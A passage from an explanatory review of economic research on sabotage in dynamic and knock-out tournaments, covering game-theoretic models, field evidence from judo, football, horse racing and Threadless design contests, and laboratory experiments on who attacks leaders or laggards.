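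A lead within reach therefore neither improves the chance of winning nor reduces later costs, so any effort or sabotage in the second-to-last stage is wasted. The same reasoning applies to every earlier stage. In every equilibrium of this version, all effort and sabotage take place in the last stage. The game with single steps has an equilibrium in which everyone works early, which is missing here only because the assumption rules out any lead big enough to survive.

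Münster argues that sabotage may deter the most able players from entering. If sabotage gives everyone the same chance of winning, able players gain nothing from their ability and suffer more attacks. If the most able stay out, a less able player is certain to win.

### What the result depends on

Gürtler and Münster list four assumptions behind the idle first round, one of which is that there are at least three players. With two, both work and sabotage in both rounds. A single rival can push the leader back only one step, and the leader can push it back in return. With the same numbers as before, a one-step lead going into the last round is worth 35 instead of 0. If the players start level, one who skipped either work or sabotage in the first round would fall behind and could expect nothing from the last round. So both players do both, cancel out each other's progress, and can each expect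 16.

Another assumption is that no player can get out of reach in the first round. If a player could advance three steps in one round, moving while the others stood still would guarantee a win, and standing still would no longer be an equilibrium. Two steps would also be enough to break the equilibrium, since a two-step lead over level rivals is worth at least 17 and standing still is worth 11. The player would have to gain the lead in a single round, because advancing one step at a time would take it through the position in which both rivals attack it.

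The lead a player needs to be safe also depends on how many rounds are left. With two rounds to go, two rivals can push the leader back four steps in total, so a leader who keeps advancing needs a lead of five to be safe whatever the rivals do. With one round to go, a lead of three is enough. A lead that is within reach early on may therefore be out of reach later, even if it has not grown. Gürtler and Münster leave open what happens if players can get out of reach but only at a high cost, a case that may matter for AI developers whose progress speeds up as they advance.

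The players must also be able to see who is ahead after the first round. If they cannot, they cannot target the leader, and working hard from the start is worthwhile. A leader may therefore want to hide its progress.

Sabotage also has to be cheap enough. Gürtler and Münster note that everyone works in both rounds if sabotage costs more than a third of the prize, which means more than 12 in their example, where the prize is 36. Punishment is one way to raise the cost, and is the subject of Klunover's *Punishment for sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (2023). In Gürtler and Münster's example, the attack itself costs 1, so the expected punishment would have to exceed 11. If saboteurs were caught one time in four, the penalty would have to exceed 44, which is more than the prize.

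The remaining assumption is that there is only one prize. Jack Welch, a former head of General Electric, favoured contests in which the worst performers lose their jobs. If only the last-placed worker is dismissed, it does not matter who comes first, so attacking the front-runner may achieve nothing. Pushing back somebody near the bottom may save the attacker's job. An employer may also want several winners because winner-take-all contests can even out the players' chances and so hide who is best. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024) start from this problem in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* and study how adding prizes affects selection.

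### When the laggard is the first target

Even with a single prize, the first attacks may target a player who is behind, because that player can have the best chance of winning. Suppose two players start level and the third starts one step behind. If they are still in those positions in the last round, the two front-runners will attack each other and the laggard will attack one of them. The laggard then wins half the time and each front-runner a quarter of the time. Münster compares such contests to a "truel", a duel between three people analysed by the economist Martin Shubik, in which the worst shot may have the best chance of surviving because the other two aim at each other.

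The front-runners can prevent this by attacking the laggard in the first round. A single push puts it two steps behind and out of the contest, which raises what each front-runner can expect from the last round from 8 to 17. Each would prefer the other to pay for the push, though, so they randomise. In the equilibrium that Gürtler and Münster describe, all three players advance, and each front-runner attacks the laggard with probability

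x = ½ + √(¼ − c / (2(V/3 − c)))

With a prize of 36 and a cost of 1, each of the two front-runners attacks the laggard with a probability of about 95%. Together they push the laggard back 1.90 steps on average, nearly twice what is needed. The laggard attacks each of them with a probability of about 5%, so each loses only 0.05 of a step on average.

The laggard has only about a 1% chance of still being in the contest after the first round. It stays in if both front-runners hold back, or if just one of them attacks and the laggard pushes one of them back at the same time. At the start, the expected payoff from the whole contest is about 16 for each front-runner and about 0.04 for the laggard.

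The laggard in this example is the player most likely to win if nobody attacks it in the first round, and the front-runners attack it for that reason. Gürtler and Münster present this as an exception to the rule that sabotage falls on favourites, but it is an exception only if "favourite" means whoever is ahead. The front-runners have to attack while the laggard can still be knocked out, because in the last round each front-runner's more urgent problem is the other front-runner.

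The result is also more fragile than the finding of an idle first round, because it requires a player to drop out of contention completely. Gürtler and Münster could solve the general version of the model only by assuming that everyone stays in contention until the end, so they show early attacks on a laggard only in the game with single steps.

In other models, the weaker player is the target for different reasons. Münster finds that "easy victims", whose work is easier to damage than other people's, suffer more sabotage and win less often. Gürtler, in *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments*, finds that in contests between teams, sabotaging a team's weaker members always hurts its performance more than sabotaging its stronger ones, so the opposing team attacks only the weaker members.

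### Sabotaging a later opponent

In a knock-out contest, a player may have reason to sabotage someone it is not yet competing against. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models four players in two semi-finals and a final. Each match is an all-pay auction, so the higher bidder always wins. The players differ in how much they value the prize, which can also represent differences in ability. Before the semi-finals, each player can spend resources to help the weaker player in the other match.

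Amegashie and Runkel call helping a stronger player's opponent "indirect sabotage", because its purpose is to stop the stronger player from reaching the final. In their model, it has the same effect as attacking that player directly. In practice, the two can differ, since people may accept praise for a rival's opponent more readily than an attack on the rival.

Suppose the players value the prize at 40, 30, 20 and 10. The strongest meets the third-strongest in one semi-final, and the second-strongest meets the weakest in the other. In an all-pay final, the stronger player's expected gain is the difference between the two valuations, so the strongest player would expect to gain 10 against the second-strongest and 30 against the weakest. In equilibrium, only the strongest player sabotages. It spends 2.5 to help the weakest, who then beats the second-strongest 71% of the time.

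This help also makes the strongest player's own semi-final harder. The third-strongest player could gain from a final against the weakest, so it now has a reason to compete and wins about 15% of the time, up from almost never without sabotage. Even so, allowing sabotage raises the strongest player's expected payoff from 10 to about 14.6, whereas it makes a one-step leader worse off in Gürtler and Münster's game.

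The difference comes from the order of the matches. In Gürtler and Münster's last round, the leader faces two rivals at once, both of whom want it to lose. In the knock-out, the second-strongest player also wants to keep the strongest out of the final, but the benefit is too small to justify helping the third-strongest beat it.

If the draw instead puts the two strongest players in the same semi-final, nobody has an incentive to sabotage. The strongest would like to face the weakest player in the final, but so would its semi-final opponent. Helping the weakest would make both of them fight harder to reach the final, and the strongest would gain nothing. If the strongest meets the weakest in one semi-final and the two middle players meet in the other, Amegashie and Runkel show that at least one player must have a reason to sabotage, but they do not find the equilibrium.

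Amegashie and Runkel give the real-world example of Howard Dean, an early favourite for the Democratic nomination in the 2004 American presidential election. Several media outlets friendly to the Republican president, George W. Bush, ran negative reports about Dean during the primaries. Amegashie and Runkel suggest that Dean might have been a stronger opponent for Bush than John Kerry, who won the nomination. They admit that it is hard to tell whether sabotage stopped Dean or he lacked support among Democrats.

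*Nice guys don't always finish last* (Klunover, 2020) studies whether players who never sabotage are at a disadvantage in a knock-out tournament. Two "hawks" both work and sabotage, while two "doves" consider sabotage wrong and only work. Each hawk meets a dove in the semi-finals, and the winners meet in the final. Players can sabotage only their current opponent, and each unit of sabotage cancels a unit of that opponent's work.

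Hawks and doves are equally likely to win a final, because a dove who faces a hawk works harder to make up for the damage, and the two end up with the same effective effort. But against any given opponent, a hawk uses more resources than a dove, because sabotage takes resources too. Reaching the final is therefore worth more to a dove, so it tries harder in the semi-final. Klunover proves that a dove is more likely than a hawk to win the whole contest, provided that all the players make some effort in every match and the hawks always sabotage. With a Tullock contest success function, a large enough prize guarantees this.

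The dove's advantage can be very small. In one example, the prize is worth 80, and a hawk's best choice in the final is to destroy 2 units of its opponent's work at a cost of 2/3. Klunover puts the chance that a dove wins the prize at 53.4%, but the example's own equation gives 50.9%. A second example, with a different form of luck, gives 50.5%.

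## Evidence that leaders attract more sabotage

Münster's model predicts that the most able player attracts the most sabotage, whereas Gürtler and Münster's predicts that the current leader does, provided rivals can still catch up. The most able player is not always ahead, since a weak football team can be a goal up against a champion. Testing the prediction about ability requires a measure of strength from before the contest, such as a world ranking or betting odds, while testing the one about position requires the score when the sabotage occurs. Field studies have mostly measured ability, and the clearest evidence on position comes from the laboratory.

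### Stronger opponents in judo and football

Judo referees give a penalty called a shido for minor offences such as bending back an opponent's finger, kicking the opponent's arm to break a grip, and defending too much. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) treats these offences as sabotage because they hinder the opponent's attack and add nothing to the offender's technical score.

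Until 2009, a fighter's first shido gave the opponent a Koka, the lowest score in judo. The International Judo Federation then abolished the Koka, so the first shido became only a warning. The penalties for further offences did not change, and a fighter still lost the fight on the fourth shido. Balafoutas and colleagues compared the last world championships under the old rule with the first under the new one, 1,422 fights in total.

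| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of shido per fighter in each fight | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Fighters with no shido | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with one | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Fighters with two or more | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Average time to a fighter's first shido | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights in which shido made the difference | 10.6% | 17.3% |

Fighters used more sabotage once a first shido no longer gave the opponent a score. The average had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so the rise did not continue an earlier trend. But most of the increase came from fighters with two or more shido, which is odd because the penalty for a second shido had not changed. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters are tempted to break the rules early when a first offence gives away no score, and that some then carry on as the fight requires. Alternatively, referees may have given a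 first shido more readily after the change.

The study measures ability by placing each fighter on a scale from 0 for the lowest world ranking in the weight class to 1 for the highest. Fighters committed more offences against higher-ranked opponents, and higher-ranked fighters committed slightly fewer themselves. The opponent's ranking mattered more than two and a half times as much as the fighter's own. The estimates imply that under the old rules, a typical fighter received at least one shido in roughly a quarter of fights against the lowest-ranked opponents and roughly two-fifths of fights against the highest-ranked. The new rule did not significantly change the effect of ranking.

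This is good evidence that abler fighters face more rule-breaking, but weaker evidence that their opponents sabotage them on purpose. A strong fighter attacks more, so the opponent spends more time defending, and excessive defence is an offence. The study also does not test whether fighters face more rule-breaking when they are ahead. Balafoutas and colleagues recorded the second of each score and penalty, but they compared fighters by ranking, not by who was leading at the time. A judo fighter also has only one opponent, so cannot choose whom to sabotage.

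Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013) find a similar pattern in German professional football in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*. In their model, the favourite gains more from honest effort than the underdog does, and effort and sabotage are substitutes, so the underdog is more tempted by sabotage. In the league data, favourites won more tackles fairly and underdogs committed more fouls.

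*Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, an earlier account of the same research by Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, covers 765 matches in the top German division between 2005 and 2008. It uses betting odds to measure ability and each team's share of the fouls in a match to measure sabotage. Because there are only two teams on the pitch, when an underdog commits more than half of the fouls, the favourite suffers more than half of them, so the finding about who commits sabotage also shows who suffers it.

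This pattern, too, could arise without sabotage. Players foul mostly when the other side has the ball, and favourites tend to have it for longer. Some fouls are also mistimed tackles, which less skilful players will make more often. The odds date from before kick-off, so they cannot show who was winning when a player committed a foul.

### Close races and interference

A jockey faces many rivals at once, so horse racing is closer to contests with three or more players, where the choice of target matters. In *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, Brown and Chowdhury (2016) studied 19,635 British races from 2011 and 2012. About 60% were handicaps, in which better horses carry more weight so that all have a similar chance of winning. The favourite won 27.5% of the handicaps and 41.4% of the other races.

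Brown and Chowdhury measured sabotage by interference, such as bumping another horse or forcing it off its line. They counted the 1,099 incidents in which race stewards found a jockey guilty. The rate was 0.68% of runners in handicaps and 0.46% in other races. After adjustment for the type of race and the horse's age and chances, the odds of interference were 1.57 times as high in handicaps as in other races. When handicaps were compared with other races ridden by the same jockey, the ratio was about 1.47.

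Races other than handicaps can also be close. Brown and Chowdhury used the betting to measure how far apart the horses' chances were, and found more interference in closer races of both kinds. Taking closeness into account reduced the ratio for handicaps from 1.57 to about 1.39, so closeness explains only part of the difference. This supports the idea that players sabotage when the result is still open. It does not show that they target the strongest horse, because the study does not compare the victims' chances with those of the other runners.

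The offenders were mostly horses with a good chance of winning. By the study's estimates, a horse with a 30% chance had about 1.7 times the odds of being the offender as a horse with a 10% chance. In judo and football, by contrast, the weaker side offended more. However, a horse's chance of winning a race already reflects the weights, so it doesn't measure the horse's underlying ability.

Offenders also finished 1.43 places higher on average than the betting predicted, and their odds of winning were 2.95 times those of other horses with the same starting price. Brown and Chowdhury interpret this as the benefit of sabotage. But some of the association may arise because a horse that is having an unexpectedly good race overtakes more rivals and has more opportunities to bump them.

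A more basic difficulty is that some of the incidents may not have been deliberate. Brown and Chowdhury left out those that the stewards judged accidental, but their example of a guilty verdict is a two-day suspension for "careless riding", after a jockey let his horse drift to the right. Horses run closer together in an even race, so careless riding would cause more interference there even if nobody intended any. Brown and Chowdhury also say they cannot rule out that the stewards watch close races more carefully.

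### Rivals who rate each other

Threadless, which sells T-shirts, holds weekly design contests in which members, including contestants, rate the entries from zero to five stars. The company prints a few of the highest-rated designs and pays their designers. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) analyses 38 million ratings that about 75,000 designers gave to more than 150,000 entries between 2001 and 2011.

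A low rating may be an honest opinion, so Riedl and colleagues look for ratings that depend on whether the voter is competing. They compare each designer's votes in weeks when the designer had an entry with their votes in weeks when they did not. They also compare the votes the same design received from competitors with those from designers who were not competing that week. If competitors give zero stars more often than these comparisons predict, the researchers treat the excess as sabotage.

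Overall, competitors were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give zero stars than designers with no entry that week. But this difference varied widely with skill, which the study measures by the average rating of a designer's previous entries. The table shows what the estimates imply for a designer with an average of 1.5 stars and one with 3.5, a level that few reach. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the chance of giving zero stars when the voter is competing.

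| | Rival's average is 1.5 stars | Rival's average is 3.5 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Voter's average is 1.5 stars | −2 | +1 |
| Voter's average is 3.5 stars | 0 | +4 |

Skilled designers downgraded other skilled designers the most, by up to 6 points at the top of the range. Less skilled designers also downgraded skilled ones, but were lenient towards each other. Riedl and colleagues suggest that being lenient towards harmless rivals helps people excuse their own harshness towards dangerous ones.

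Measuring sabotage by zero-star ratings may exaggerate this contrast. A design that an honest voter would give zero stars cannot be rated any lower, so sabotage of a very weak entry does not show up in the data. Saboteurs also gain less from targeting weak entries, because replacing an honest one-star rating with a zero removes only one star from a rival's total, compared with four stars when the honest rating is four.

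Two changes at Threadless in 2005 help show that the voting was strategic. In the first, the company doubled the prize from $500 to $1,000 and announced this on the day it took effect. Over the next six months, competitors became 2.2 percentage points more likely to give zero stars, relative to designers who were not competing. Riedl and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the test with a false date four weeks earlier. On average, competitors were still less likely than other voters to give zero stars after the change, but the gap had narrowed from 3.7 points to about 1.5.

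The other change concerned designers' votes for their own entries, which are self-promotion and not sabotage. Threadless began to remove entries early if they averaged below 1.5 stars after 100 votes. Before this, designers voted for themselves at no particular time, on average near the middle of the sequence of votes. Afterwards, they did so about a quarter of the way through, when a five-star vote could still save the entry. Pride in their work alone would not explain the change in timing.

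Riedl and colleagues estimate that sabotage alone changed the winner in 12% of contests, and in 25% of close ones. These rates are surprising because the contests averaged about 400 entries. In a large contest, damaging one rival helps every other contestant, so the saboteur receives only a small part of the benefit. The economist Kai Konrad had therefore predicted that sabotage would matter little when there are many players. But an earlier paper from the same data, *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2019), found more sabotage in larger contests and more self-promotion in smaller ones.

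The 2019 paper also gives a simple reason why the stronger entrants do most of the sabotage. Suppose a designer's chance of winning is v/S, where v is the total rating of their own entry and S is the total for all entries. Removing d stars from a rival raises that chance by

v/(S − d) − v/S = v × d / (S × (S − d))

The gain is proportional to v, so a designer whose entry has twice the rating gains twice as much from the same act.

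Part of the reason weaker competitors were the main culprits in judo and football may be that a fighter has to choose between attacking and spoiling the opponent's attack, and the weaker fighter has less to gain by attacking. This reason doesn't apply at Threadless, where the designs are complete before voting starts, so downgrading a rival takes no effort away from designing. Laboratory results also disagree about who sabotages. The 2019 paper cites an experiment by Harbring and colleagues that found "a battle of the giants", with most sabotage between able players.

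Threadless provides evidence only on whether ability attracts sabotage, because the site hid average ratings until voting closed. Voters could recognise a talented designer or a good design but could not see who was ahead.

The same data cast some doubt on Münster's argument that sabotage may deter the ablest players from entering. Riedl and colleagues estimated how much sabotage each entry had suffered and checked whether its designer entered again the next week. A one-standard-deviation increase in sabotage made the least skilled fifth of designers about 16% less likely to return and the most skilled fifth about 12% more likely. Riedl and colleagues suggest that skilled designers find fierce competition engaging. But the designers saw only their final average, not individual votes, so they were reacting to a disappointing score and could not know that rivals had caused it.

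### Who is ahead at the time

*Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) provides direct evidence on the effect of current position. In its experiment, three people competed over several rounds and could sabotage each other. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, players who were ahead at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than the others. Expecting this, people also worked less in the early rounds, as Gürtler and Münster's model predicts, which gives organisers a reason to hide interim results.

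An experiment with birds separates appearance from ability more clearly than any of the sports studies. Male bowerbirds build decorated structures called bowers to attract females, and they wreck the bowers of other males. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite work by Madden in which researchers added unusually large numbers of berries to some bowers, and rivals destroyed those bowers more. The berries did not make the owner a better builder, so his apparent success drew the attacks.

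The score has a more complicated effect in football. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* (2023) covers European matches and separates the effects of position and ability by measuring position with the goal difference and ability with the betting odds. Fouls became rarer as the goal difference grew in either direction, and yellow cards were most frequent when one goal separated the teams. Weaker teams committed more fouls, including those that earned a yellow card. Neither the score nor the difference in strength affected the number of red cards.

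The peak at a one-goal lead fits the idea that sabotage is worthwhile only while the leader is within reach. However, it does not show that leaders were the victims, because it combines fouls by the leading team with fouls by the trailing team. Referees may also show more yellow cards when a match is tense.

Leaders can have their own reasons to foul. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a study by del Corral and colleagues of the Spanish league in the mid-1990s, when the reward for a win rose from two league points to three. After the change, winning teams became more likely to sabotage the teams behind them and have a player sent off. A team one goal up near the end of a match needs only to stop its opponent from scoring, and a foul can do that as well as good defending.

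There are also signs that being behind provokes misconduct other than sabotage. *Dissent, sabotage, and leader behaviour in contests* (2019), which also covers European football, found that teams with less ability were more likely to commit sabotage, while teams that were losing were more likely to protest against the referee's decisions. Protest may express frustration, but it doesn't directly damage the other team's play. Counting all bookings together could therefore make protests by losing teams look like sabotage of the leader.

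### Sabotage that removes a share of the rival's work

The effect of ability also depends on whether each unit of sabotage removes a fixed amount of the rival's output, as in most of the models so far, or a fixed share. Breaking one of a factory's machines removes that machine's output, but cutting the factory's electricity supply by a tenth slows all its machines, so a large factory loses more output than a small one.

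*Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-player contest in which sabotage multiplies the rival's output by a factor instead of subtracting from it. In its model, the more productive player does not necessarily suffer more attacks, and sabotage can be heavier when the players are close in productivity.

When a player's chance of winning equals its share of total output, as in the Tullock function, a stronger and a weaker player can have almost the same reason to sabotage each other. Suppose one produces 80 units and the other 20. If the weaker player cuts the stronger one's output by a tenth, to 72, its own chance rises from 20% to 20/92, or 21.7%. If the stronger player cuts the weaker one's output by a tenth, to 18, its chance rises from 80% to 80/98, or 81.6%. These gains of 1.7 and 1.6 percentage points are smaller than the 2.6 points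 an attacker gains from the same cut when both players produce 50 units.

Which player attacks more then depends on costs and on how much each values winning. The judo and football results are consistent with this, because Liu and colleagues claim only that the abler player does not always suffer more sabotage. Their finding about close contests also fits the horse-racing data, but Brown and Chowdhury derive the same prediction from a model in which sabotage subtracts from output.

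The result does not hold when a player chooses among several rivals. Suppose a player produces 20 units and has two rivals, one producing 60 and the other 20. Cutting the strong rival's output by a tenth raises the player's chance of winning from 20% to 21.3%, while cutting the weak rival's by a tenth raises it only to 20.4%. With three or more players, sabotage that removes a given share of output makes the strongest rival a more attractive target, as long as attacking that rival takes no more effort than attacking any other.

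### Detection and reprisals

Most sabotage outside sport leaves no public record, so field studies rely on judo, football and racing, where officials write down offences. The data contain only the offences that officials notice and decide to punish, so a jockey whose interference the stewards miss is counted as honest. If officials watch famous competitors or the leader more closely, the records will overstate how often those competitors are victims. The Threadless data avoid this problem because the site stored every vote, but Riedl and colleagues can identify sabotage only as a statistical excess and cannot say which votes were dishonest.

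Laboratory experiments, which record every act of sabotage and so do not rely on referees' decisions, have also found more sabotage of able players, including one by Vandegrift and Yavas in which people competed in pairs. Because the evidence comes from several settings, the claim that able players attract more sabotage is fairly secure for contests with clear rules and small penalties. The claim that being ahead attracts more sabotage is weaker, because it depends mainly on one line of experiments and the football data do not clearly identify the leader as the victim.

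Firms and states face different risks when they sabotage a rival. In sport, the rules fix the penalty for an offence regardless of the victim's strength, and Threadless voters are anonymous, so they need not fear revenge. But a powerful firm can sue or cut off supplies, and a powerful state can strike back. For firms and states, the rival whose setback would help the saboteur most may therefore also be the most dangerous to attack.

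Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a player can sabotage either of two rivals. Successful sabotage would raise the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if the target is the front-runner and by 6 if it is the second-placed rival. If each attack costs 2, the front-runner is the better target, with a net gain of 8 compared with 4. If likely reprisals raise the cost of attacking the front-runner to 7, the net gain falls to 3 and the second-placed rival becomes the better target. None of the field studies measures this trade-off. Attacks on weapons programmes come closer to it because the victim may be able to retaliate.

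## Whether a laggard gives up or sabotages

Before it chooses a target, a laggard has to decide whether to attack. One argument implies that a laggard near the end of a race will attack out of desperation, and another implies that it will be too discouraged to attack.

The desperation argument is that the leader is in most danger of sabotage just before it finishes. This depends on two premises. The first is that a setback to a leader one step from the finish may change who wins, whereas later luck can easily undo a setback early in the race. The second is that a laggard facing a leader that close to the finish will probably lose if it does nothing, so a failed attack or a punishment would leave it little worse off.

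According to the discouragement argument, a distant laggard has little reason to sabotage, because sabotage doesn't move it forward. After a successful strike, the laggard must still complete all its remaining steps before the leader makes up the lost ground. If it has many steps left, it will probably lose anyway, and it will have spent resources on the strike. A distant laggard cuts its productive effort for the same reason.

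### What one setback is worth

The points race can decide between the two arguments, at least for a laggard who must strike now or never. (A laggard who can hold the strike in reserve has a harder choice.) Pushing the leader back one step, from *a* to *a* + 1, raises the laggard's chance of winning by

G(a,b) = W(a+1,b) − W(a,b) = C(a+b−1, b−1) / 2^(a+b)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula comes from asking when a single setback changes the winner. It does so only if the laggard takes its last step at a moment when the leader has taken exactly *a* steps, which would have been enough without the setback. The race must then last exactly *a* + *b* rounds, and the laggard must win the last of them. Its other *b* − 1 wins can fall anywhere in the earlier rounds, which gives C(a+b−1, b−1) possible sequences, and each sequence has a probability of 1/2^(a+b).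 At (1,2), for example, there are two such sequences of three rounds, so the gain is 2/8, or 25 percentage points.

| Gain from one setback, in percentage points | Leader needs 3 | Leader needs 2 | Leader needs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard needs 2 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 25 |
| Laggard needs 3 | 15.6 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Laggard needs 4 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 12.5 |
| Laggard needs 5 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Laggard needs 6 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 4.7 |

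Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a strike costs 14. A laggard two steps from the finish would strike when the leader has one or two steps left, but not three. A laggard four steps away would strike when the leader has two or three steps left, but not one. A laggard five steps away would never strike.

So the desperation argument holds for a laggard who is close behind, and the discouragement argument for one who is far behind. When the leader advances, the value of a strike rises if the new gap is less than two steps, stays the same at exactly two, and falls if the gap is larger.

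Relative gains can hide this. A strike triples the laggard's chance of winning at (1,4), from 6.25% to 18.75%, but only doubles it at (1,2), from 25% to 50%. The absolute gain is smaller at (1,4), 12.5 percentage points compared with 25, so the strike may not be worth its cost there.

The assumption of equal odds in the points race also makes the desperation argument look stronger than it is. In Vickers's race, players choose their effort and pay for it. His figures imply the following gains in expected payoff from one setback, again for a prize of 100.

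| Steps left: leader, laggard | Points race | Vickers's race |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 18.75 | 26 |
| 1, 2 | 25 | 18 |
| 2, 3 | 18.75 | 15 |
| 1, 3 | 18.75 | 6 |

A player with two steps left now gains most from striking when the two are level, because whoever gets ahead works harder and the other slackens. A laggard with three steps left loses most of its reason to strike once the leader has only one. At a cost of 14, it would strike when the leader has two steps left but give up when the leader has one, whereas in the points race it would strike in both cases. Discouragement therefore sets in sooner when effort is costly and players can choose it.

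### The risky leap

A desperate laggard can also gamble with its own progress. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish this from sabotage because sabotage always has a victim, while a risky move need not. A football team that sends its goalkeeper forward in the last minute is gambling, as is a firm that abandons a proven design for an untested one.

Suppose the laggard in the points race can make a leap that uses no resources and is equally likely to move it one step forward or one step back. At (1,4), a step forward raises its chance of winning from 6.25% to 12.5%, and a step back lowers it to 3.1%. The average is 7.8%, so the gamble is worth taking even though it adds no progress on average. The same gamble is a mistake for a player well ahead. A player that needs one step when its rival needs three wins 87.5% of the time without the leap and 84.4% with it.

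If the laggard can make only one of the two moves, and the strike still costs 14, its choice depends on how far it is from the finish. At (1,2), the strike gains 11 after its cost, and the leap gains 6.25. At (1,4), the strike loses 1.5, and the leap gains 1.6. The leap is also slightly better for a laggard with four steps left when the leader has two or three. So when a cheap gamble is available, a more distant laggard gambles instead of sabotaging.

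In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) works out how long a follower keeps gambling before giving up. Two players pay a running cost to stay in a contest and cannot return once they quit. At any moment, the player who is ahead has some chance of winning. Each player can advance at a steady rate or take a risky move, which makes progress uncertain and may be faster or slower on average.

In equilibrium, the follower takes the risky move at every position where it stays in the race, even if that move is slower on average than the safe one, because it takes the lead if the move goes well and can quit to avoid further costs if it goes badly. Without the risky move, the follower would quit as soon as it fell behind, as in the model by Fudenberg and colleagues in which the smallest lead ends the race.

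Suppose the prize is 100, staying in costs 2 per period, the leader wins at a rate of 10% per period, and players discount the future at 2.5%. The safe move advances a player one step per period, and the risky move advances the same distance on average, with a standard deviation of one step. Liu's equations imply that the follower gambles until it is about 3.3 steps behind. Doubling the prize raises this threshold to only 4.6 steps, and halving the standard deviation lowers it to 1.6.

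A leader usually plays safe. But if the risky move is moderately better than the safe one on average, by up to about 0.16 steps per period in this example, the leader also gambles when the follower is close to quitting. It does so because a little more progress would drive the follower out, and the lead is large enough to absorb a bad result.

In Liu's model, a follower can stay in the race without threatening the leader's project. The players cannot attack each other, so the model does not show whether a desperate player would prefer sabotage to other moves.

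Evidence that laggards gamble is mixed. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, cite a study of weightlifting by Genakos and Pagliero, in which competitors just behind the leader took the most risk. Those further back took less, which looks more like discouragement than desperation. In work by Nieken and Sliwka, which they also cite, the leader can protect its position by copying the follower's gamble when both gambles tend to succeed or fail together, since neither player then gains on the other. Overconfidence can also reduce gambling. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, show that players who overestimate their ability may take less risk than rational ones.

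### Favourites and underdogs in the laboratory

An experiment at the University of Bonn tested whether weaker players stop sabotaging when their prospects are poor. Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004), in *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*, put students in groups of three for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, a player could pay 5 talers, the laboratory's currency, to raise one rival's cost of effort by a fifth of its normal level, or 10 talers to raise both rivals' costs by that amount. The players then saw everyone's costs and chose their efforts. A wheel of fortune picked the winner, and each player's chance of winning equalled their share of total effort. The winner received 1,500 talers and the others 500 each.

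Some players were "favourites" and others "underdogs", whose effort cost 1.4 times as much. According to the "resignation" hypothesis, underdogs attack favourites less when a larger share of the group are favourites. The results supported this, as underdogs sabotaged a lone favourite 73.67% of the time but sabotaged each favourite 49.50% of the time when they faced two.

In theory, everyone should have sabotaged everyone else in both groups. The model's equations imply that if all the others sabotage, an attack on a favourite is worth about 14 talers to an underdog when there is one favourite and about 11 when there are two, and it costs 5. With two favourites rather than one, the gain was a fifth lower but the rate of sabotage was a third lower, so the underdogs gave up more readily than the change in payoff justified.

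Resignation is only one possible reason. An underdog who hurts one of two favourites also helps the other, and people may see little point in choosing which strong rival will beat them. Even when there was just one favourite, the underdogs did not clearly single it out. They sabotaged each other 66.83% of the time, which is not significantly less than the 73.67% for the favourite. More importantly for a dynamic race, every round began afresh, so nobody in this experiment had fallen behind. The underdogs were weak players, and a strong player who has fallen behind may act differently.

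Sabotage also seemed to discourage its victims more than the extra cost explains. In some rounds, two favourites had each suffered one attack and the underdog none, but the underdog still had the highest costs of the three. It should therefore have made the least effort, but on average it made more than the favourites. Harbring and colleagues suggest that deliberate harm discourages people more than a handicap they started with. If that is right, a strike against a leader may set the leader back by more than the steps it destroys. But some players worked harder the more sabotage they suffered, and some of them spent more on effort than they could win.

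### Teams that are behind

Football scores change during a match, so researchers can compare how the same kind of team behaves when it is ahead and when it is behind. Deutscher and Schneemann (2017) studied this in *The impact of intermediate information on sabotage in tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, using German professional football matches played between 2010 and 2013. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, a later study of European matches, found that favourites who were losing badly were more inclined to increase their unsporting behaviour than underdogs who were losing.

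This is what one would expect if a strike is useful only to a laggard who can exploit it. Suppose the laggard in the points race wins each round with probability q instead of one half. The gain from a setback becomes

C(a+b−1, b−1) × q^b × (1 − q)^a

At (1,4), this is 20.7 percentage points for a laggard who wins 60% of rounds and 6.1 for one who wins 40%. At a cost of 14, the stronger laggard sabotages and the weaker one gives up, although both are equally far behind. Frustration could produce the same pattern in football, though, because a favourite has more reason than an underdog to be angry about losing badly.

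Leaders foul too, so a rise in sabotage does not necessarily come from desperate laggards. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful*, studied the same move to three points for a win as del Corral and colleagues did in *The effect of incentives on sabotage*. They compared how teams played in the league with how the same teams played in a competition whose incentives had not changed. After the reform, teams attacked more but also sabotaged more, and the number of goals stayed about the same. Once ahead, teams brought on more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts on goal. Like sabotage, adding a defender makes the laggard's remaining effort less likely to succeed.

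Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach found no sign that being ahead or behind affected how well teams played. They studied 573 European knock-out ties, each played over two games, in which a random draw decided which team played the first game at home. Home teams won 53% of the first games and lost 21%, so the draw made one team more likely to start the second game in the lead. Teams drawn at home first should therefore have gone through more often if laggards became discouraged, and less often if laggards recovered by gambling. Teams at home in the second game went through 52.2% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.

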